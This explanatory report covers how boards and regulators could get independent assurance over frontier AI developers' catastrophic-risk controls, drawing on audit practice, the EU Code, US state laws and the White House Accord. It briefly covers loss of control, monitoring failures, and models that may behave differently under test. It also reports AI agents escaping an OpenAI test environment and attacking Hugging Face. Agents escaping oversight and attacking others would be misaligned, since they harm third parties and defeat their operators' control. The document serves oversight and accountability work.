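# Assuring boards and regulators that an AI company's catastrophic-risk controls work

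## What assurance over catastrophic AI risk is, and what is missing today

Assurance is an evidence-based conclusion about whether a stated claim holds, given by someone other than the people responsible for the matter. Company boards have long relied on outside accounting firms to check the accounts, and on internal audit teams to check whether the company manages its risks as its executives describe. More recently, researchers have asked what assurance would look like at frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) was among the first papers to propose it. Schuett revised the argument in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), which the journal *Risk Analysis* accepted the following year.

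The most important claim at a frontier developer is that the company's controls keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as a filter that blocks certain answers or a rule that a committee must approve each release. Leading developers set out many of their controls in a safety framework, their own published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

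### Catastrophic harms and the controls against them

The industry usually sorts catastrophic risks into three technical domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses this grouping. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the same three domains, lists loss of control separately from advanced autonomy, and adds harmful manipulation.

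A model could supply weapons expertise that an attacker lacks. Developers test whether a model gives real help, train it to refuse, and run classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous outputs. These controls fail at a measurable rate, as Gomez and colleagues point out. They also don't stop a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it without the classifiers, so preventing weapons misuse also depends on server security.

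To protect against large cyberattacks, developers rely heavily on measures around the model: limits on who gets access, monitoring for abuse, and a team that can cut off an account and contain an incident. The threat can change too fast for a yearly review to keep up. In August 2025 Anthropic described attacks in which people used its model but still directed the operations themselves. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

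Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can no longer correct or stop it. It can happen during internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself, often before or without releasing it publicly. Controls include limits on what an unreleased model can reach, logs of what it does, alarms for odd behaviour, and people with the authority to shut it down. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and judged that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees risk management at OpenAI. He wants the world to judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

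### Evaluation, risk report, audit and inspection

Four activities produce documents about these controls, and people often take one for another.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | One model's capabilities or safeguards | How that model behaved in those tests |
| Company risk report | The developer | The risks and controls that management chooses or has to cover | What management believes and will state |
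| Audit | An assessor independent of those responsible | A stated claim, against criteria | Whether the claim holds, on the evidence examined |
| Regulatory inspection | A public authority with legal powers | Compliance with the law | Whether the authority found a breach |

Criteria are the standards an assessor uses to judge a claim. When a firm such as KPMG or EY audits a company's accounts, the criteria are established accounting rules. Frontier AI has few such rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, describes using outside testers to confirm the developer's own results, probe its safety claims with different methods, or provide expertise or staff. The Forum excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from the report's scope. It also concedes that few organisations can do the testing well and that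 results are hard to compare without technical standards for capability evaluations.

Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, use "frontier AI auditing" to mean rigorous third-party verification of developers' claims about safety and security. Evaluations can supply evidence for such an audit, but a company can commission many of them without anyone checking whether it followed its own safety framework.

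Some work falls between a company's self-description and an audit in which the assessor sees the evidence. For example, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive underlying evidence.

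### The three lines and the chief audit executive

Many large companies, especially banks, divide the work on risk according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line builds and sells the product and runs the controls. The second line oversees risk by advising, monitoring and challenging the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

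The chief risk officer is a manager who tells the board how large the risks are and what the company is doing about them. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far it can trust that account. In Schuett's example, the chief audit executive might report that the method for evaluating risks is flawed.

"Internal audit" here always means the independent function, though the term can also mean any audit by a company's own staff. Engineers who attack their own company's model to find weaknesses do internal audit in that looser sense. They usually answer to research or product managers, so their findings may never reach a director.

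External auditors are more independent of management than any employee, but they typically have less access and assess a company at a single point in time. Schuett therefore treats them as a complement to internal audit. Companies can also bring outside specialists into an internal audit team.

Frontier developers do not fit the model neatly. In a job advertisement for a researcher, OpenAI describes a Preparedness team that measures dangerous capabilities, keeps safeguards on track and sets the targets they must meet. The researcher would also help build new safeguards, so the team both runs controls and oversees them. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over the head of safety's role. Joint leadership may well help safety staff influence research early,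 but the executive who hears a safety objection is then also responsible for research progress. This gives the board more need of someone outside that reporting line.

### Controls on paper and controls in use

Auditors assess a control's design effectiveness and operating effectiveness separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its aim if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it worked as described over a given period.

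For example, a fire door's design is effective if the door would hold back flames when shut, but the door does not operate effectively if staff wedge it open every afternoon because the corridor gets hot. Nobody will discover this from the building plans.

Equifax, the American credit bureau, had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but investigators of its 2017 data breach found that it had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched and that attackers had used them. Gomez and colleagues cite the case as a warning about audits that cover only governance, because a company's committees and documents can be in order while its technical controls fail.

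A company might have a rule that no model goes into use without sign-off from a safety committee. To judge the rule's design, an assessor would ask whether the committee gets the test results in time and has the power to refuse. To judge its operation, the assessor would need a list of every model that went into use over the past year, including those only staff used, and would check each for sign-off.

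### Where assurance stops today

Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that assurance at frontier developers was "largely confined to narrow technical domains". Developers commissioned outside tests of particular capabilities and safeguards. METR looked for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research for scheming and deception, and Irregular for skill at offensive cyber operations. Developers also held ISO security certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant examines a service company's controls over its customers' data. The researchers found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance, organisational controls, or developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. External checks also largely left out the internal use of models before release.

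Schuett reached much the same view in his revised article, writing that there was "hardly any assurance of developers' internal governance". He used public information and acknowledged that companies might have structures they had not disclosed. A board may well receive confidential reviews, but regulators and the public could not rely on reviews they never hear about, so the gap in assurance is real as far as outsiders can tell.

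Gomez and colleagues sort possible audits by whether they examine the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response, protection of the weights), or the governance above it (board oversight, release decisions, escalation). They rate model audits as the most expensive and disruptive, and the quickest to go out of date because new jailbreaks and versions keep appearing. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting. The researchers based these ratings on judgement rather than measurement, but if they are roughly right, developers have, somewhat oddly, paid for the most expensive and shortest-lived kind of assurance and mostly gone without the cheapest. This is probably because testing grew out of research, where the skills already were.

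Developers know how to prove that a control works when a customer or certifier asks. OpenAI's *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls*, another job advertisement, describes a governance, risk and compliance team that makes controls "provable" and uses repeated audits to improve its systems for evidence. The team's stated field is security and privacy, but a company could apply the same method to release decisions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for signatories to assign responsibility for assurance over how they handle systemic risk.

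### Schuett's case for internal audit, and its limits

Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party must answer for work that another party does and knows more about.

Schuett then gives reasons why the information may be wrong even when nobody means to mislead. Developers may never test for some capability, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who test a model during training are often the ones who build it, and they want to ship it. Most tests also record only what a model does, not why, which would make them unreliable if a model learned to behave differently under test. Several safety frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards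 fall short, and because a pause would be extremely costly, everyone involved has a motive to find the safeguards adequate.

An independent team could check how the company chooses its evaluations, sit in on the discussion of results, test whether staff follow the substance of the safety framework, and report its findings to the board. It could also give worried engineers a place inside the company to raise concerns. Schuett mentions the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when directors who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information dismissed him as chief executive, and then had to resign. He does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. The episode is mainly evidence that gaps in a board's information can have large consequences.

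He acknowledges substantial drawbacks and limits. Internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months, which he would have welcomed. Senior managers can gain informal control over the audit team, whatever its formal reporting lines. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both AI and internal audit. In the first version he added that the team would be expensive and no "silver bullet", and that there was not much empirical evidence for the benefits he described. Studies from other industries link internal audit to stronger financial controls and less fraud, but he doubted that those findings would apply to AI companies. He could cite a survey in which 86 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies aiming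 to build artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team, but the survey measured expert opinion rather than the effects of such teams.

Schuett also notes that nobody has yet written an audit methodology for frontier AI, partly because there is no settled good practice to audit against. This is a more serious difficulty than he allows, because without criteria, even an independent and competent auditor can report only that a company did what it said it would do. Such a report is still useful, since a board might otherwise believe that a safety framework is working when staff have never implemented parts of it. There is therefore a good case for internal audit on incentives and information, but its effect on catastrophic risk is unproven.

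### Whether developers have since set one up

In 2023, none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appeared to have an internal audit team, but at least two of them now have one. Two undated OpenAI job advertisements, *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* and *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, describe an audit team that is building the function "from the ground up". Both jobs are in the finance department. The team is to look for the company's largest and newest risks, and the advertisements name six fields: finance, operations, compliance, data, technology and cybersecurity. Catastrophic risk could fit that description, but it is not on the list.

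Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX*, an undated job advertisement, describes a post that reports to the company's Head of Internal Audit. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The post exists to prepare Anthropic to list on the stock market and then operate as a public company. Its holder will report on compliance to the board and its audit committee. The duties do not include controls against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, though a colleague's might.

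Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta already seemed to have internal audit teams when Schuett examined their filings. It is unclear whether their board-approved audit plans include the controls against catastrophic risk, and the same is now true of OpenAI and Anthropic.

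## Establish what the board and each regulator are owed

Anyone reporting on a whole company's controls first needs to know who is entitled to the report and what it must cover. Directors can ask their own company for almost anything, and under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, they are expected to oversee its main risks. A regulator can demand only what a specific law entitles it to. Lawmakers and officials have written most of the relevant rules since mid-2025: a European code of practice, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a voluntary accord between six companies and the White House.

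These instruments create duties of disclosure, assessment and independent conclusion. Disclosure requires the company to publish or file its own account. Assessment requires testing or analysis, which the company's own staff may do. Only an independent conclusion counts as assurance. Illinois will require one by law from 2028, the European code calls for one for the board, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised one.

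| Instrument | Kind of duty | Who reports to whom | On what, and how often | On whose evidence | If a report is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | Disclosure and assessment for the regulator; assurance for the board | Developer to the EU's AI Office; internal audit or an equivalent to the board | Report on each model before release, normally updated every six months for the most capable; framework assessment at least yearly; no set interval for assurance to the board | The developer's and, in most cases, outside evaluators' | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
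| California SB 53 | Disclosure and self-assessment | Developer to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Framework, reviewed yearly; report with each new model; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | The developer's | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Validation of AI auditors | No report from developers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
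| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure and self-assessment | Developer to the public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework; report with each new model; incidents within 72 hours | The developer's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Disclosure, then an independent conclusion from 2028 | Developer to the public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general; auditor on the developer | Regular summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 72 hours; yearly audit | The developer's, joined by the auditor's in 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
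| White House Accord | Voluntary independent assessment | Control teams, internal checkers and an outside auditor or evaluator to a board committee | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended; no set interval | All three groups' | No legal penalty |

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with them. A developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's section on catastrophic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this section would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

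Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. If the Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must justify the judgement that the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also give all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples are a sensible demand because an official can use them to check whether a score means what the developer thinks it means.

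Before releasing a model, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable. A signatory that relies on either exception must justify it in the report. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest version of the model, to its written reasoning where there is any, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

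All of this concerns models, usually one at a time, but the Code deals with the company as a whole in two other places. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and must record every lapse and the reason for it. The signatory may carry out this assessment itself. Commitment 8 also requires somebody to assure the board, or a similar independent body, that the company's processes and measures for systemic risk are adequate.

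The Code presumes that a company has met this part of Commitment 8 if it divides the work in a particular way:

- A board committee or independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives in charge of activities such as research and product development own the risks.
- An executive with no responsibility for those activities monitors how the company manages them.
- A chief audit executive or someone similar provides assurance, with the support of an internal audit function "or equivalent" and external assurance "as appropriate".

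Chen reported that OpenAI put research and safety under one executive. That arrangement would not fit this pattern if the same executive also held the monitoring role. OpenAI could give that role to someone else or show that it meets the commitment by other means.

Commitment 8 omits much of what a board would need to rely on it. The Code does not specify how often the assurance must be given, what criteria the assurer should use or how strong the conclusion must be. The AI Office does not automatically see the assurance either. The model report must include reports by outside evaluators and outside security reviewers where confidentiality allows, but it need not include an internal auditor's opinion to the board, so a regulator who wants that opinion will have to ask for it.

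Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind the Code, which carries no fines of its own. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, including for incorrect or misleading replies to a formal request. A company that never arranged assurance for its board probably would not be fined for that alone, but it would find it harder to use the Code as proof of compliance.

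How well officials can use these powers depends on staffing levels. When the Code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to change how it recruits technical staff. Model reports are long and technical, and a small unit could easily lack the time to assess them properly.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish a report with each new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of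 its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The developer writes all of these documents itself and must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run a channel where employees can anonymously report concerns about catastrophic risk, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports give a board one source of information that managers have not written, but they aren't assurance, because nobody has tested the claims.

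A developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the penalty.

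New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

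A duty to report incidents helps only if the developer notices them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A regulator could have read every document OpenAI filed that spring without learning that the company's monitoring would fail in this way, because finding that out would have required testing the monitoring.

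California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A developer can therefore be sued over its public assurances about safety under laws much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he describes, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

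Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's version is right, even an authority that can legally compel disclosure couldn't find out within weeks what had happened inside the company. That is a reason to want an assessor with access before anything goes wrong.

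### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers, with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act resembles the laws in California and New York, but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a wider shift from transparency to verification.

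Under Illinois's frontier AI safety law, the duties to disclose to the state and to protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later. Developers must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security summaries of their risk assessments for internal deployment. They must also report critical incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), also lists rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing results.

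The audit's value will depend heavily on its criteria. *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, which the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary wrote before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every alarm from an internal agent within an hour. The auditor can use the log to count the alarms and measure the delays. If the developer promises only "appropriate" monitoring, the auditor would probably have little basis for finding a violation.

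Developers may therefore respond to the audit rule by promising less. They have some reason not to, because their frameworks are public and the European code requires signatories to assess whether theirs are adequate. A clean audit in Illinois will show only that a company kept its promises, but that would still be a real improvement on the little outside checking that Gomez and colleagues found.

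Illinois requires audits, but there is no established profession of frontier AI auditors to carry them out. California began to address this problem in October 2026, when it enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who is fit to audit, while SB 53 still governs what developers disclose. Even if not required to, a developer preparing for its first Illinois audit would do well to ask whether its chosen firm could pass California's process.

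### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The document fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its clauses, which commit each company to four layers:

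1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
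3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the people who run the controls and the people who check them, to receive reports from all of them, and to ensure that the company deals with what they find.

In one respect, this instrument gives directors more than any of the others. The board committee hears directly from an outside assessor as well as from the company's own staff, so a manager can't hide bad news by leaving it out of a summary. Regulators get nothing from it, because the reports go to the committee and no clause requires the company to send them to a public authority.

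The phrase "operating as intended" also narrows the audit, because it covers the operating effectiveness of controls but not their design. A monitoring system that reliably catches every attack its engineers thought of, and misses the rest, is operating as intended. To give the board a fuller answer, an external assessor would have to agree on a wider scope with the company.

The internal team is also in an awkward position because it must both check the controls and ensure that the company repairs them. In the three lines model, oversight staff can do both, but an internal auditor who manages a repair must later judge her own work. Companies can avoid this by having one group manage the repairs and internal audit check them, though the Accord does not require this separation.

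The Accord also has no criteria for the auditor to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. The signatories will meet regularly to establish standards. The Accord does not set qualifications for auditors or explain what makes one independent. A company may choose an "auditor or evaluator", so a specialist who tests one model's behaviour could arguably satisfy the clause without looking at release decisions. It does not require anyone to publish the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

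### Dates and standards

Some of the gaps began to close after a meeting on 3 December 2026, when the White House said that the signatories had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports that the companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

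It is a little odd that the auditor starts up to a month before the minimum standards are in place. An auditor could use the time to learn how the company works and point out where a draft standard is too vague to test. But a first opinion by the end of January would have to rely on barely finished criteria and cover controls with hardly any operating record. A director at that first committee meeting should expect a plan for the audit and be wary of a clean result.

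OpenAI says its agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The missing criteria may come from the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, says that the companies want to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and would run it without government oversight. Developers know more than anyone else about how their controls work, and shared criteria would let a board compare its company with others. But the companies would be setting standards for their own controls, which would give them a strong incentive to choose standards that they all already meet.

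Joint standards also carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warns that the Accord's promise of regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In response, a company's lawyers might keep its contributions bland. Giving outside members a vote on the standards would help with the conflict of interest but wouldn't by itself remove the antitrust problem.

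### Whether to start with promises

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the American administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president argued for this approach when the White House presented the Accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that several layers of audit and review should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

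Starting with voluntary audits is faster than waiting for a legal requirement. The signatories promised to have auditors in place three months after signing, whereas the Illinois audit duty will start about eighteen months after the governor's signature. A voluntary start also makes sense because good audit criteria don't exist yet. Companies and auditors can try several methods and drop the ones that fail, while a legislature that wrote detailed rules today could lock a poor test into law. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

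Critics doubt that the companies will hold themselves to much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Crowell & Moring recall that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. Three years later the models were far more powerful, agents had broken into other companies' systems, and states were passing laws. This precedent suggests that voluntary commitments are rarely enough on their own, though it doesn't prove that they fail, since things might have gone worse without them.

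Desai (2026) raises a more practical objection in *Schellman CEO*, an article on who will audit the AI auditors. She welcomes the Accord but points out that two developers could both honour it with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope that left out the largest risks, and customers could still take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work.

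Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. Law firms that write about the burden of new rules also want to win clients. Desai's interest is a good reason to question her remedy, especially accreditation, which could exclude small technical groups that understand models better than most accountants do. But she describes the gap accurately, as anyone can confirm by reading the one-page text.

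The voluntary start seems worth having on balance, mainly because it could put an outside assessor in front of a board committee a year before Illinois requires an audit. The committee can also fix many of its defects by writing the criteria and the auditor's independence into the contract, insisting that the scope include internal deployment, and publishing the result. But binding competitors or the committee's own successors requires legislation. Congress is considering one candidate, the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation.

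### One body of evidence, several conclusions

A developer that has signed both the Code and the Accord and operates in all three states can use much of the same evidence for its board and each regulator, though a single report may not satisfy them all. For example, a log of who approved each internal use of a model would be useful to the European AI Office, an Illinois auditor and a board committee.

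The conclusions are harder to share, because each instrument concerns a different claim. Commitment 8 of the Code is about whether the company's measures are adequate. The Illinois audit is about whether the company complied. Under the Accord, the external assessor must say whether the controls work as intended. A company could comply perfectly with an inadequate framework, or have a well-designed control that failed for a month. A report that combined these claims in one favourable sentence would mislead at least one reader.

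Confidentiality is another reason the documents differ. The board can receive the full findings. The AI Office receives model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, while a public version may have to omit details that would help an attacker. Anyone who shortens the findings for another reader should keep the conclusion and its exceptions intact, and say what kind of material they removed.

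## Define the claims so that they cover the whole company

An assessor can't test the statement "our controls are adequate" because it doesn't specify which controls, which harm, what period or what would count as failure. Someone first has to break it into smaller claims that evidence could disprove, then check that those claims cover every part of the company where a catastrophe could originate.

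### From a promise to a testable claim

The obvious starting point is the developer's safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses how an outside reviewer could turn a framework into something measurable. The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The result is easy for outsiders to follow, but two reviewers may read the same vague commitment very differently.

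A more exact method is to turn each commitment into an objective and list the controls that should achieve it. In Homewood and colleagues' mock example, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To achieve this objective, the company names two people to monitor the safety case, keeps an escalation protocol for the engineer on call, sorts user feedback, reviews its threat model every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer picks controls at random and checks whether each is in place.

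The company could do all five things and still have an inaccurate safety case if the two monitors missed what had changed. A good claim therefore covers the result as well as the activity.

Homewood and colleagues also consider grading the maturity of each process on a five-step scale from "reactive" to "optimized", with the middle step as the usual target. Grading suits work such as forecasting when a model will reach a dangerous capability, where a yes or no would mean little. But it is expensive, and a mature process can still produce a bad forecast.

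The most useful claim for a board is a sentence that names the models, the control, the control's intended result, the period and any exceptions. A promise to review every alarm from an internal agent within an hour, as in the Illinois example, would still need to name the models, the period and any exceptions.

### What each level of audit can establish

Claims about a developer's controls concern its models, the systems around them, or the people who govern both. Gomez and colleagues compare audits at these three levels.

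| Level | What an audit can establish | What it can't establish | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests reflect what the model can do, and whether classifiers block harmful outputs under attack | Whether staff would notice an attack that got through, or whether the weights are secure | Fast, as new jailbreaks and model versions appear |
| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in live use | How often attacks on the model succeed, or whether the company should have released it | Moderately, as infrastructure changes |
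| Governance | Whether the right people take decisions with the right information | Whether the technical controls work | Slowly, unless the company reorganises |

An audit at one level leaves questions that auditors can answer only at another level. For example, a system audit might show that staff catch most successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) within minutes, but not whether they face ten a month or ten thousand. Combining all three levels costs the most, but Gomez and colleagues judge that it gives the most durable assurance, because auditors at one level may notice that something has gone wrong at another.

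The levels need different audit schedules. Gomez and colleagues consider yearly audits suitable for governance and stable systems, quarterly or twice-yearly audits for models and the fastest-changing systems, and automated checks for controls that need constant watching. They put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a model could have three successors within a year of being tested.

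Governance findings usually stay valid for longer, but a reorganisation can invalidate them at once. OpenAI's reported decision to put research and safety under one executive would have made any earlier finding about who hears safety objections out of date.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone reviews it. Deciding which changes are material is hard because the field has no agreed threshold. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the European code leaves this decision to the developer. An assessor would do better to agree a list of material changes with the company before the audit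 starts.

### How a sound finding can mislead

An assessor can reach a wrong conclusion about a company by treating a sound finding about one part of it as if it held for the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They describe four forms, and internal deployment can make each one worse.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's chat product refuses to help with cyberattacks. That finding may not hold for the developer's other systems, which may include versions adapted for particular customers, previews for partners and, for its own researchers, a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems may be able to read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs.

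In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. If they do, an audit that covers only products would miss the most capable model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an OpenAI test environment, where an auditor of the company's products would have had no reason to look.

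To avoid this error, an assessor needs an inventory of every model in use and a way to check that it is complete. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine computing hardware alongside models, systems and governance. A large training run or internal deployment uses chips even if it is missing from the inventory. If the company can't account for its chips, it may not fully understand its own activities, or it may be hiding something.

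Even a complete inventory can mislead, because the same model behaves differently under different settings. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. Suppose an assessor tests a model with a strict filter. Within two weeks, an engineer might relax the filter because customers complained about needless refusals, and a colleague might give the model access to a web browser. The weights are the same, but customers are no longer using the system that the assessor tested. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems lack even the limited pressure for stable versions that outside customers create, and that staff with the right permissions can rewrite a model's instructions or connect it to new tools without any release that would prompt a review.

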